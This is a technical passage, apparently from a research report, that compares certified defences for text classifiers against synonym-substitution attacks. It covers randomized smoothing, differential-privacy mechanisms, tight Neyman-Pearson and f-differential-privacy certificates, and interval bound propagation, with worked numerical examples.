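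A longer text does help if the classifier can work with a smaller share of its words. With only five of 200 words visible, D for two altered words falls to about 0.05, and a unanimous vote could survive up to 25 altered words instead of six. Whether five words are enough depends on the task. A news article usually has many words that indicate its topic, so some of them are likely to remain visible. The sentiment of a review may depend on one or two words, and most copies will hide them. With 90% of the words masked, Zeng and colleagues could train a classifier on news topics but not on short film reviews.

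Huang and colleagues found the same difference among longer texts when they retested RanMASK. On satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words, the median certificate covered seven altered words. On IMDB reviews, which averaged 231 words, it covered only two, as many as on news items averaging 38 words. Masking 95% of the words worked for the long articles, but on IMDB it reduced accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing.

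## Can the random noise favour closer synonyms?

SAFER chooses every word in a perturbation set with equal probability, so it is as likely to replace "good" with any loosely related word in the set as with a close synonym. Zhang and colleagues, who built Text-CRS, call this unrealistic and blame it for low certified accuracy. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) make a similar criticism in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. When they increased SAFER's noise to gain certified robustness, its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

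Favouring closer synonyms should make the random copies easier to classify, but it also makes them depend more on the submitted word, which the attacker may have chosen. If "good" and "excellent" share the same set of possible replacements, all equally likely, swapping one for the other doesn't change the distribution of the copies. When closer synonyms are more likely, the same swap does change the distribution, and the certificate has to bound that change.

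### Noise that falls in steps

Text-CRS takes its noise from the staircase mechanism, which researchers designed as a more accurate replacement for Laplace noise. For a number that one record can change by at most Δ, pure differential privacy requires only that the noise density change by a factor of at most e^ε over a distance of Δ. The Laplace density falls gradually by this factor. The staircase density stays flat, drops by a factor of e^ε, stays flat for a distance of Δ and drops again, so the densities at two points no more than Δ apart differ by at most one drop.

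*The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2012) proves that, under a mild technical condition, staircase noise is the best possible. Its advantage over Laplace noise is large only when ε is large. With Δ = 1 and ε = 5, the average size of the noise is 0.2 for Laplace and 0.083 for the best staircase. At ε = 1, the averages are 1 and 0.96, and for ε of 0.1 or less they differ by under 0.05%.

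Text-CRS uses values of ε from 0.02 to 0.1, so it gains almost nothing from this accuracy. It also puts the first drop a full step from the centre. *Instance-Optimal Moment Estimation in the Add-Remove Model of Differential Privacy* (2026) still uses staircase noise to estimate statistics, and its formula would put the drop about half a step from the centre. Staircase noise is useful to Text-CRS because it has steps on which to place words.

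### Placing synonyms on the steps

Zhang and colleagues sort each word's synonyms by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two word vectors point in the same direction. The word itself has rank 0, its closest synonym rank 1, and so on. The probability that the defence replaces the word with the synonym of rank k is proportional to e^(−εk). In their example, the list for "good" has five words and ε = 1. "Excellent" has rank 1 and "admirable" rank 4, so "excellent" is e³ (about 20) times as likely as "admirable" to replace "good".

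They set ε to 5/s, where s is the number of words on the list, so the last word always has about e^(−5), or 0.7%, of the weight of the first. With s = 250 and ε = 0.02, the nearest 50 words get 64% of the draws, compared with 20% under equal chances, and the furthest 50 get about 1%. The original word is still kept only 2% of the time.

The certificate measures an attack by adding up the ranks of the replacements. Swapping one word for its third-closest synonym and another for its fifth-closest uses eight steps. If pA is a lower bound on the leading label's score and pB an upper bound on the runner-up's, the certificate covers every attack whose total is at most

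max{ (1/(2ε)) · log(pA/pB), −(1/ε) · log(1 − pA + pB) }.

These two pure-privacy limits are the same as those for Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, because each step can change a probability by a factor of at most e^ε. The first comes from PixelDP's condition and the second from the sharper condition.

With ε = 0.02, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the first expression is 115 and the second is about 196. All the words in the text share those 196 steps. An attacker could move one word to rank 195, 19 words to rank 10, or each word of a 39-word text to rank 5. In a 50-word text, the allowance averages just under four steps per word.

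The limit grows only in proportion to the list. With 50 synonyms and the same scores, it is 39 steps, again 78% of the list. Zhang and colleagues estimate scores from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, so with two labels even a unanimous vote on a 250-word list certifies only 444 steps, while moving two words to the ends of their lists takes 498. If the attacker may choose any listed synonym, Text-CRS can therefore never certify two replacements from full lists, whereas SAFER can certify any number of swaps within closed classes.

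### Does a swap shift the noise?

The proof in Zhang and colleagues' appendix represents the random replacements as positions on a list of synonyms, and a substitution as a shift along that list. For the original text, the noise is centred on the original word's position. For the altered text, the same noise is shifted so that it is centred on the substitute's position.

When someone submits "excellent", the defence actually uses the list for "excellent", which has its own order, because it doesn't have access to the original word, "good". The objection that follows comes from this report's own reading of the appendix, not from a published critique.

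For the certificate to hold, a swap counted as r steps must not change any word's rank by more than r. Distances have this property because of the triangle inequality. If "excellent" is 1 unit from "good", no third word can be more than 1 unit closer to one of them than to the other. Ranks don't always have this property, because they depend only on the order of the words, not on how far apart they are.

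Suppose a closed class has 250 words, and "excellent" is the closest synonym of "good". Zhang and colleagues give the similarity of these two words as 0.788, which is an angle of 38°. The other 248 words form two equal groups. Group A is slightly more than 38° from "good", on the opposite side from "excellent". Group B is about 38.3° from "good", on the same side as "excellent". All of group A ranks ahead of group B in closeness to "good", but group A ranks last in closeness to "excellent", because it is 76° away and group B is less than a degree away.

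Now take a review in which only this word can change, and a base classifier that answers "negative" for words in group B and "positive" for all the others. With ε = 0.02, the draws are as follows:

| Word drawn | Submitted word is "good" | Submitted word is "excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" or "excellent" | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Group A | 88.6% | 7.4% |
| Group B | 7.4% | 90.4% |
| Positive score | 0.926 | 0.096 |

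Given enough samples, Text-CRS certifies the original review for 95 steps. A swap that it counts as one step reverses the label.

The shift and the actual defence match when words share a list and their ranks behave like distances. This is true of a closed class of two words, since each ranks itself first and the other second. It can also be true of larger classes if the words are arranged regularly, but the method doesn't ensure that.

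For a shared list, a defender could repair the certificate by measuring each swap by the largest change it causes in any word's rank. In the example, that change is 125 steps, so the certificate for 95 would no longer cover the swap. If the lists contain different words, no finite value is large enough, for the same reason that WordDP's proof fails.

Text-CRS reports higher certified accuracy than SAFER in almost all of its experiments, but these scores count predictions that pass the published test, and some of those predictions may be safe without having been proved safe.

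### Noise in a vector space

If the defence adds noise to vectors instead of ranks, swapping a word moves the centre of the noise but doesn't change its shape. Zhao and colleagues use this in a defence called CISS. They motivate it with a theory of cause and effect, but the certificate relies only on the noise.

CISS has three stages. A small convolutional encoder turns the text into a list of numbers s(x), the defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number, and BERT classifies the result with the help of an added decoder. The smoothed classifier keeps its label for any change to s(x) with a straight-line length below

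R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 1, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 2.33.

This radius applies to the encoder's output, so CISS also has to calculate how far word swaps can move that output. It does this with the layer-by-layer interval bounds of Jia and colleagues, which give each number in s(x) a lowest and highest value over all the listed substitutions. The largest possible move is at most

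R̂ = √( Σ max(upper − current, current − lower)² ).

If R̂ is no larger than R, no combination of listed synonyms can change the label. For example, if the encoder produces 100 numbers and substitutions can move each by at most 0.2, then R̂ = √(100 · 0.04) = 2, and the prediction passes if R is at least 2. If substitutions can move each number by 0.3, R must be at least 3. The bound is conservative because it assumes every number can reach its worst value at once, and perhaps no single sentence makes that happen.

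Comparing R with R̂ does give CISS a guarantee about words, so Zhang and colleagues are too harsh when they object that it provides a radius only in its own vector space and not in terms of words. However, CISS only determines whether a text is certified against an attack that may replace every word. It doesn't give a graded answer, such as "safe for up to four replacements".

Interval bounds loosen rapidly with depth, and Zhao and colleagues couldn't get a usable result by applying them to BERT. CISS needs these bounds only for the small encoder, because BERT runs after the noise is added and so counts as post-processing. PixelDP similarly has the option of adding noise after an early layer.

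The encoder also adapts to the noise during training. A penalty applies whenever R̂ comes too close to R or exceeds it, which pushes the encoder to give interchangeable texts similar outputs. When Zhao and colleagues varied σ from 0.5 to 4, certified accuracy on Yelp reviews stayed between 90.1% and 90.5%. Doubling the noise has little effect if the encoder can also double the scale of its output. With no limit on the number of replacements, CISS certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews, compared with 69.2% for SAFER.

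Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, present a defence called Text-RS that adds Gaussian noise directly to the word vectors. Because no encoder comes before the noise, the distance from a word to its furthest listed synonym can be looked up. If the attacker replaces several words, the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. With the same σ for every word, L replacements that each move a word by at most a therefore move the text by at most a√L. If R is 2.33 and every synonym lies within 0.5 of its word, the certificate covers 21 replacements. With rank steps or 1-norm distances, the total would grow in proportion to L instead.

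The noise needed is large. Word vectors often have 300 coordinates, and adding Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to each coordinate moves the vector a distance of about 17, far more than the distance of 0.5 between a word and its synonym. The classifier must therefore learn to label texts in which every word has moved well past its neighbours.

Text-RS therefore adjusts σ to the word. Words with distant synonyms start with stronger noise, and training can reduce it. For several replacements, the theorem requires

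σᵢ ≥ 2√d · aᵢ / (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

for each replaced word i, where aᵢ is the distance to its furthest synonym. The paper defines d as the share of words replaced, but the proof needs the number. With that correction the formula is right, as long as σᵢ stays the same after the swap.

The noise generally doesn't favour closer synonyms, because the replacement word has its own σ. Suppose two synonyms have almost identical vectors, but one gets 20% more noise. In 300 dimensions, the length of the noise varies so little that a classifier could identify the word from one noisy vector about 98% of the time. It could then give the two words different labels, although the theorem treats them as almost the same input. Using one σ for every word, or at least for all the words in a closed class, would fix this.

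Zhang, Yao and colleagues report accuracy under attack, measured on 500 texts per dataset, rather than certified accuracy. On IMDB, a CNN with Text-RS was 81.8% accurate under PWWS, compared with 5.3% without a defence. Their "certified prediction" tests whether one label is clearly ahead on the noisy copies, which doesn't show that the lead would survive an attack.

### Mechanisms built to hide text

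Privacy researchers also replace words at random, but to let people share a message without revealing its exact wording. Ordinary differential privacy would require "good" and "Tuesday" to be almost equally likely to produce any given output, which would make the shared text close to nonsense.

Metric differential privacy relaxes this by making the limit depend on distance. A mechanism M satisfies it if, for any words w, w′ and y,

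P(M(w) = y) ≤ e^(ε·d(w,w′)) · P(M(w′) = y),

where d is the distance between words, usually between their vectors. As *Driving Context into Text-to-Text Privatization* (2023) explains, the idea comes from location privacy, where an app might report a place near the user instead of the exact address. If all pairs of different words were at distance 1, the definition would reduce to ordinary differential privacy.

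The multivariate Laplace mechanism takes a word's vector, adds noise z with density proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖), and returns the word nearest to the result. By the triangle inequality, moving from w to w′ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(ε·d(w,w′)). Finding the nearest word is post-processing, so the same bound applies to the probability of returning any given word. In n dimensions the noise has an average length of n/ε, so with 300-dimensional vectors even ε = 150 gives an average length of 2.

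The truncated exponential mechanism of Carvalho, Vasiloudis and colleagues, in *TEM*, avoids adding noise to vectors. It chooses a word y from the whole vocabulary with probability proportional to

e^(−(ε/2) · min(d(w,y), γ)),

where γ is a cutoff beyond which all words count as equally far away. To save time, the mechanism treats these distant words as one option and picks among them at random if that option wins.

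Unlike Text-CRS and WordDP, this mechanism both gives every word the same list of options and uses a true distance as the utility, so a swap can't change any utility by more than the distance between the two words. Carvalho and colleagues designed it for privacy, but one could build a certified defence from it by randomising each word independently and averaging the classifier's scores. The two limits in Text-CRS's formula would then apply to the total distance of the attacker's swaps.

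Unrelated words can dominate the draws because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose a word has ten synonyms at distance 0.3 and 50,000 unrelated words at distance 5 or more, with γ = 5. At ε = 2 and scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the certificate would cover a total distance of 1.96, enough for six swaps. But the unrelated words, despite their small individual weights, would together account for 98% of the draws. Raising ε to about 4.5 would reduce their share to 10%, but the certificate would then cover a total distance of 0.87, enough for only two swaps.

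### Training on privately altered text

In *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations*, Xu and colleagues used such mechanisms to create extra training data. They also introduced the truncated Gumbel mechanism, which usually considers only a few close words. It draws a random number k, which averages about 12 for IMDB's vocabulary of 145,901 words. It then takes the k words nearest to the original, including the original, adds random noise to their distances, and returns the word with the smallest noisy distance. Very occasionally k covers the whole vocabulary, so any word can become any other.

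They made four altered copies of each training text, kept the original label and retrained the classifier. They compared it with a network trained by Jia and colleagues' method, which aims at the certificate itself. A genetic search attacked both by combining replacements drawn from the same privacy mechanism. The results for IMDB reviews with the truncated Gumbel mechanism were:

| Natural logarithm of ε | Accuracy under attack, certified training | Accuracy under attack, altered copies |
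|---|---|---|
| 4.67 (strongest noise) | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| 14 | 47.4% | 43.3% |
| 17 | 58.6% | 60.2% |
| 38 | 79.9% | 86.2% |
| 86 (weakest noise) | 81.0% | 89.7% |

Training on altered copies did better when the noise was weak, but much of that advantage existed before the attack. On unaltered reviews, the network trained this way scored about 89% and the other about 81%. In the last row, the attack had no effect on either network. With the multivariate Laplace mechanism, training on altered copies did better on IMDB only when ε was above about 150.

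The comparison also favours the altered copies, because the attack drew its words from the same mechanism that made those copies. Certified training protects against a fixed list of synonyms, while Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their random replacements don't always preserve meaning. They call a model "certified robust" on a text if it classifies the text correctly through a set number of attacks, but this only measures accuracy under those attacks.

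Privacy noise in the training data can't supply the missing proof. The retrained network processes the submitted text without randomness at prediction time, so there is no private choice of words and no stable average. A defender could also run the mechanism at prediction time, but the published privacy guarantee would be too weak to help. For IMDB's vocabulary, the privacy proof requires ε times the distance between the two closest words to exceed 25.8, which allows even a swap between those two words to change a probability by a factor of about 160 billion. To certify a two-label prediction against that swap, the defender would need more than a trillion random copies of the text, all classified with the same label.

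## How much strength is lost by the choice of privacy definition?

The loss is small when the attacker swaps one word and large when they swap ten. In the example below, with ten swaps and two labels, the best possible test certifies a prediction if its score is above 0.951. With the same random copies, pure differential privacy certifies it only if the score is above 0.9995, and total variation distance can't certify it at all.

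Each privacy definition summarises how the random copies of two texts differ. Pure differential privacy keeps only the largest factor by which any outcome's probability can change, even if that outcome almost never occurs, while total variation distance keeps only the total amount of probability that moves. A certificate must hold in the worst case consistent with the summary, so the same noise can give certificates of different strength under different definitions.

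### One mechanism, two swaps

Suppose every word belongs to a closed synonym class of four. The defence keeps each word with probability 0.4 and switches to each of the other three with probability 0.2. If the attacker swaps "found" for "discovered", the probability of drawing "found" falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the probability of drawing "discovered" rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The other two words are as likely as before. No probability changes by more than a factor of two, so ε is ln 2 per word. (Drawing all four words equally often would make any lead safe, but the uneven version keeps the copies closer to the input, and it lets us compare the proofs.)

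For two swaps, group privacy gives ε = 2 ln 2 = ln 4. With two labels, PixelDP's condition then requires a top score above 16/17, or 0.941, while the sharper condition for pure privacy requires a top score above 7/8, or 0.875.

To find the total variation distance, we need the whole distribution. We consider only the two swapped positions of a random copy, and subtract the number that contain the attacker's word from the number that contain the original word. Each unit increase in this difference doubles the odds that the copy came from the original text rather than the altered one.

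| Balance | Likelihood ratio, original to altered | Probability given the original text | Probability given the altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| −2 | 1/4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The copies in the top two rows are more likely under the original text, by 0.12 and 0.16, so the total variation distance is 0.28. Under SAFER's rule, the gap between the two scores must exceed 0.56, which means the top score must exceed 0.78.

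### The worst classifier

The best possible test uses the full table. It rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the most reliable way to tell two distributions apart. The defender knows the leading label's score on the original text and nothing else about the base classifier. The lemma identifies the classifier with that score that would do worst after the attack:

1. Sort the possible random copies by likelihood ratio, starting with those that most favour the original text.
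2. Go down the list, giving each copy the leading label, until the total probability under the original text equals the observed score. If the last group is too big, use only part of it.
3. Add up the probabilities of the same copies under the altered text. The total is the lowest score that the leading label can have after the attack.

This classifier gets its score from the copies that become rarest when the attacker switches texts. Any other classifier with the same score must replace some of them with copies further down the list, which are more likely under the altered text.

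The worst classifier with an observed score of 0.78 gets 0.48 from using all of the top two rows and the other 0.30 from the middle row. The attack lowers its score to 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.50, which is a tie. The tight threshold is therefore 0.78, the same as for total variation distance.

The two agree because the worst classifier stops in the row where the ratio is 1. It has taken every copy that favours the original text and none that favours the altered one, so its loss is the full 0.28. With a third swap, it has to go further down the list and the thresholds separate:

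| Words swapped | PixelDP's condition | Sharper pure-privacy condition | Total variation distance | Tight test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.875 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.939 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.9995 | impossible | 0.951 |

### Ten swaps

With ten swaps, the balance runs from −10 to 10. The probability of balance b under the original text is the coefficient of z^(10+b) in (1 + 2z + 2z²)^10, divided by 5^10. The balance is positive with probability 0.739 under the original text and 0.147 under the altered one. The total variation distance is the difference between these two probabilities, 0.593. Since it exceeds 0.5, even a unanimous vote isn't enough to certify the prediction.

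For the tight test, copies with a balance of −1 or more have a total probability of 0.928 under the original text and 0.410 under the altered one. The altered total is 0.090 short of one half, and some of the copies with a balance of −2 make up the difference. Those copies are four times as likely under the altered text, so they add only 0.022 to the original total. The threshold is the new original total, which is 0.951 when computed from unrounded values.

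Pure privacy does badly here because its bound has to cover a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. That factor occurs only when all ten original words survive, which happens in about one copy in 10,000. The average balance is 2, which corresponds to a factor of four.

Total variation distance fails for a different reason. It allows the leading label's score to fall by 0.593 whatever its starting value. But a score of 0.951 can fall by at most 0.451, because the classifier must give the leading label to many copies that become more common after the attack.

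The thresholds also determine how many copies the defender must classify. Suppose every copy votes for the same label and the defender uses a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound at 99% confidence. The defender then needs 91 copies under the tight test, 9,430 under the sharper pure-privacy condition, and about 4.8 million under PixelDP's.

### From PixelDP to tight certificates

PixelDP's proof was loose for images too. Lecuyer and colleagues set their Gaussian noise with a standard formula that gives one (ε, δ) pair and works only for ε up to 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* compares their guarantee with a tight one for the same noise. With σ = 1 and scores of 0.99 and 0.01, PixelDP's proof covers 2-norm attacks up to 0.55, and the tight proof covers them up to 2.33. As the classifier's confidence approaches 1, the tight limit grows without bound, but PixelDP's never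 exceeds 0.57σ.

Li and colleagues had improved on PixelDP's limit in 2018 with an analysis based on Rényi divergence, but that was still loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter closed the gap in 2019 with the Neyman–Pearson argument. For Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio depends only on how far a noisy image lies in the direction of the attack. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. If the leading score is p and the attack has size d, the score afterwards is at least

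Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With two labels, this stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For any larger attack, some base classifier with the same score would change its answer, so no proof that uses only the score can do better.

On ImageNet, the new classifier had a certified accuracy of 37% for attacks of size 1 and an ordinary accuracy of 57%. PixelDP's ordinary accuracy was 37.7% when its noise was set for attacks of that size. The two classifiers used different networks, so the proof may not account for the whole improvement. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter replaced the name PixelDP with "randomized smoothing" because their analysis no longer used differential privacy.

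Their formula doesn't apply directly to words. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) extended the argument to discrete inputs in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. Their mechanism keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the others, chosen uniformly at random, as in the example above. They tested it on images but note that it also works for fixed-length token sequences.

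Lee and colleagues compared proofs on a single network that classified black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Their proof certified an average of 3.46 changed pixels per image, while the Gaussian proof certified 1.80. For attacks on three pixels, certified accuracy was 53.9% with their proof and 27.2% with the Gaussian one.

A tight certificate can still underestimate a particular network. Lee and colleagues checked every possible attack on one or two pixels of these images and compared the results with their certificates:

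| Pixels changed | Certified accuracy | True accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

Narrowing this gap requires information about the classifier beyond its score. For small decision trees, Lee and colleagues could compute the worst attack exactly.

### The same test for text

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the likelihood-ratio test to text. The paper describes the test as a knapsack problem, in which the worst classifier is found by filling a bag to a given weight (the observed score) with the least valuable items (copies that are rare after the attack). Only the swapped positions affect the ratios, so the amount of computation depends on the number of swaps and not on the length of the text.

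One of the two kinds of noise studied masks each token with a fixed probability β. As with RanMASK, the leading score can fall by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of random copies of the original and altered texts, which is 1 − β^d after d swaps. Using this distance doesn't weaken the certificate for masking or for SAFER's random substitution, because every random copy is either equally likely under both texts or impossible under one of them.

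The other kind of noise replaces a token with any other token in the vocabulary. Pure privacy is the wrong summary for a defence like this, which is unlikely to produce any particular word. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the defence keeps each token with probability 0.1. One swap changes the probability of drawing the original token by a factor of about 5,600, so the sharper pure-privacy condition requires a top score above 0.9999. But the swap moves only a tenth of the total probability, so the tight test requires only 0.600.

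This replacement noise is at least as good as masking for the same score and the same probability of changing a token, if the defence is at least as likely to keep the original token as to replace it with any particular other token. Chen and colleagues prove that the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows.

### f-differential privacy

The tight proofs seem to show that differential privacy was the wrong tool, but the fault lies in reducing it to one (ε, δ) pair. A mechanism satisfies many such pairs at once, because a larger ε allows a smaller δ. For two labels, the argument behind the sharper pure-privacy condition also works with a positive δ, and the top score then has to exceed

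1 − (1/2 − δ)/e^ε.

The pairs for ten swaps give very different thresholds:

| ε | Smallest possible δ | Top score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.593 | impossible |
| ln 2 | 0.446 | 0.973 |
| ln 4 | 0.302 | 0.951 |
| ln 8 | 0.181 | 0.960 |
| ln 32 | 0.040 | 0.986 |
| ln 1,024 | 0 | 0.9995 |

Total variation distance uses the top row, and pure privacy uses the bottom row. The pair with ε = ln 4 gives exactly the tight threshold. A defender who knew the whole curve could pick the best pair for each attack size, but would also need the sharper condition, because PixelDP's original condition requires a score of about 0.99997 even with its best pair.

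f-differential privacy, which Dong, Roth and Su proposed in 2019, keeps the whole curve. It asks how well someone could guess which of two neighbouring inputs produced a random output. The guesser can make two kinds of error: saying "altered" when the input was the original, or saying "original" when it was altered. Reducing one error usually increases the other. A mechanism is f-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs, a guesser whose first error rate is α has a second error rate of at least f(α).

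A text classifier can act as the guesser if we read "negative" as a guess that the copy came from the altered review. If it labels 78% of the copies of the original review "positive", its first error rate is 0.22. Its second error rate is the share of copies of the altered review that it labels "positive", which is the score we want to bound. For the mechanism with two swaps, f(0.22) = 0.50, so this score can't fall below 0.50.

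Lyu and colleagues turn this into a general certificate. If the leading label's score is at least p and every other label's score is at most q, the prediction is safe when

f(1 − p) > 1 − f(q).

The left side is the lowest score the leader can have after the attack, and the right side is the highest score any other label can have. For Gaussian noise and an attack of size r,

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ).

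Substituting this into the condition and solving for r gives

r < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

which is the tight limit that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had found without differential privacy.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that f and the full curve of (ε, δ) pairs contain the same information. This holds even when the neighbouring relation is one-way, for example when an attacker can add records but not remove them.

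f-divergences are a different idea with a confusingly similar name. An f-divergence condenses the difference between two distributions into one number. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, use such numbers to certify predictions under many kinds of noise, and Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees*, studies how the choice of divergence affects the result.

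The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the word mechanism, it gives a threshold of 0.826 for two swaps and 0.984 for ten. Both thresholds are better than those from pure privacy but worse than those from the tight test. One family of f-divergences measures the smallest δ for each ε, so using the whole family recovers the tight result.

### Defences with several steps

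For a single round of noise, f-differential privacy gives the same result as the Neyman–Pearson argument. Its advantage is that it can combine several rounds, even when each depends on the results of earlier ones. Many defences try to adapt to the input, for instance by adding less noise to some inputs than others. An attacker who changes the input may then also change the noise, and several published certificates do not account for this.

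Lyu and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing later steps to adapt only to the noisy outputs of earlier ones. If step i adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σᵢ, the whole procedure has the same guarantee as a single step with standard deviation

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …).

Two steps that each use √2 times the usual noise are therefore equivalent to one step with the usual noise. Adapting the second step to the first doesn't weaken the guarantee.

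Their image defence has two steps. First, a network takes a noisy copy of the image and produces a mask that dims the irrelevant parts. The defence then applies the mask to the original image, adds fresh noise and classifies the result together with the first noisy copy. The attacker may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount, so dimming part of the image reduces the total change they can make, and the second step can use less noise. If the mask removes three quarters of the pixels and leaves the rest unchanged, the noise in that step halves.

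Lyu and colleagues tested this against ordinary smoothing on three tasks:

- **Small photographs on large backgrounds.** They placed CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions along the edges of larger images. At the largest size and σ = 1, ordinary accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 33.8% for standard smoothing and 41.3% for the best alternative. Without the added backgrounds, the method had no clear advantage.
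- **Faces.** The task was to tell whether a person's mouth was slightly open. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 45.0% to 79.3% for attacks that change each pixel value by up to 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-step scale.
- **ImageNet.** At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.5% for changes of up to 0.001.

The gains are large when most of the image is irrelevant and small otherwise. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds instead of 12. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same approach to combine many steps of a diffusion model, which gradually removes noise from an image.

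Composition can also cover an attacker who tampers with both the training data and the input. In one of the defences in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks*, the defender splits the training set into N parts, trains a model on each and picks one of the models at random. If the attacker changes R training examples, they can affect at most R of the models. When the noise at prediction time has a given δ for some ε, the combined defence has

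R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ

for the same ε. The paper's experiments use images, but this formula works with any noise at prediction time. With 100 parts, five changed examples and two swaps in the word mechanism, the total variation distance rises from 0.28 to 0.316, and the top score needed rises from 0.78 to 0.816.

No one seems to have published a certificate for text that uses f-differential privacy. Chen and colleagues' test is just as strong for a single round of noise, but it doesn't combine adaptive steps.

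The gains that Lyu and colleagues found may not carry over to attacks limited to L words. They point out that their masking doesn't help when the attacker's total change is limited in the 2-norm, because the attacker can put all of it into the pixels that the mask keeps. An attacker with L swaps could likewise use them on the words that the second step keeps.

Masking is more promising when the attacker may swap every word, because each word left out of the second step is one fewer swap to guard against. In the word mechanism, using three words instead of ten would lower the required score from 0.951 to 0.822. But the defence has to choose those three words from a noisy copy of the submitted text, and guarding against the attacker's influence on that copy would cancel part of that reduction.

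## How do certified defences compare in accuracy and running time?

SAFER has the best-supported certified accuracy on IMDB. Ye and colleagues used it with BERT to certify 87.35% of test reviews against an attacker who may replace every word with a listed synonym. With a CNN, it certified 81.16%, only slightly more than interval bound propagation, which adds no random noise and needs one pass through the network instead of SAFER's 5,000.

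Many of the other published comparisons are unreliable. Some papers present accuracy under attack as certified accuracy, and some count only texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly. The tests also used LSTMs, CNNs and BERT, which are far weaker than current language models. Readers can use the scores from these tests to compare the defences, but not to estimate how accurate a certified classifier could be today.

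### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation finds a lower and an upper limit for every value the network computes, valid for any choice of listed synonyms. It starts with the word vectors. For each word, Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over the synonym set. These limits form a box that contains the vectors of all the synonyms.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, a and b, with "good" at (0.6, 0.2), "decent" at (0.4, 0.5) and "fine" at (0.5, 0.1). The box runs from 0.4 to 0.6 in a and from 0.1 to 0.5 in b. If a unit in the next layer computes 2a − b, its value over the box lies between 2(0.4) − 0.5 = 0.3 and 2(0.6) − 0.1 = 1.1. The true values for the three words are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.9. The upper limit is too high because it combines the first coordinate of "good" with the second coordinate of "fine", and no word on the list has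 both.

The calculation continues this way through each layer. If an activation function never decreases, applying it to the two limits gives the new limits. An LSTM also multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers, so the method computes the four products of their limits and keeps the smallest and largest. Jia and colleagues worked out a similar rule for attention, which weights words by their relevance to one another. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case that the final limits allow, no combination of synonyms can change the prediction.

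This certificate has no sampling error. Carrying two limits through the network costs only a few times as much as classifying the text normally.

Because the limits loosen with depth, the network has to learn to keep them tight. Jia and colleagues train it to minimise

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper limit on the worst-case loss,

where κ sets how much weight the certificate gets. Training begins with the boxes shrunk towards the original words and gradually expands them to full size. The network also learns a transformation of the word vectors that makes each synonym set fit its box more closely.

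Jia and colleagues applied the method to CNNs, bidirectional LSTMs and a simpler model that averages the word vectors of a review. They also used it with attention to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and on that task too they report 75% accuracy under a search attack. Their CNN's 74.2% certified accuracy on IMDB is guaranteed because it comes from the limits themselves. Po-Sen Huang and colleagues published a similar method in the same year.

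Training on interval bounds lowers accuracy on ordinary text. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025), a CNN's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 89.7% with standard training to 81.7% with training on interval bounds, and a bidirectional LSTM's fell from 89.1% to 77.6%.

### Limiting the derivatives instead

Bouri and Saoud propose a cheaper method, the growth bound matrix. For each output i of a network and each input coordinate j, the matrix has an entry M_ij that is at least as large as the derivative of i with respect to j, ignoring its sign, for every allowed input. If an attack moves coordinate j by δ_j, output i therefore moves by at most

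Σ_j M_ij · |δ_j|.

For example, suppose an attacker swaps ten words, each with a 300-coordinate vector. Each coordinate moves by at most 0.02 and every derivative is at most 0.01. The output can move by at most 10 · 300 · 0.01 · 0.02 = 0.6. The prediction is safe if the correct label's lead is too large for such changes to overturn.

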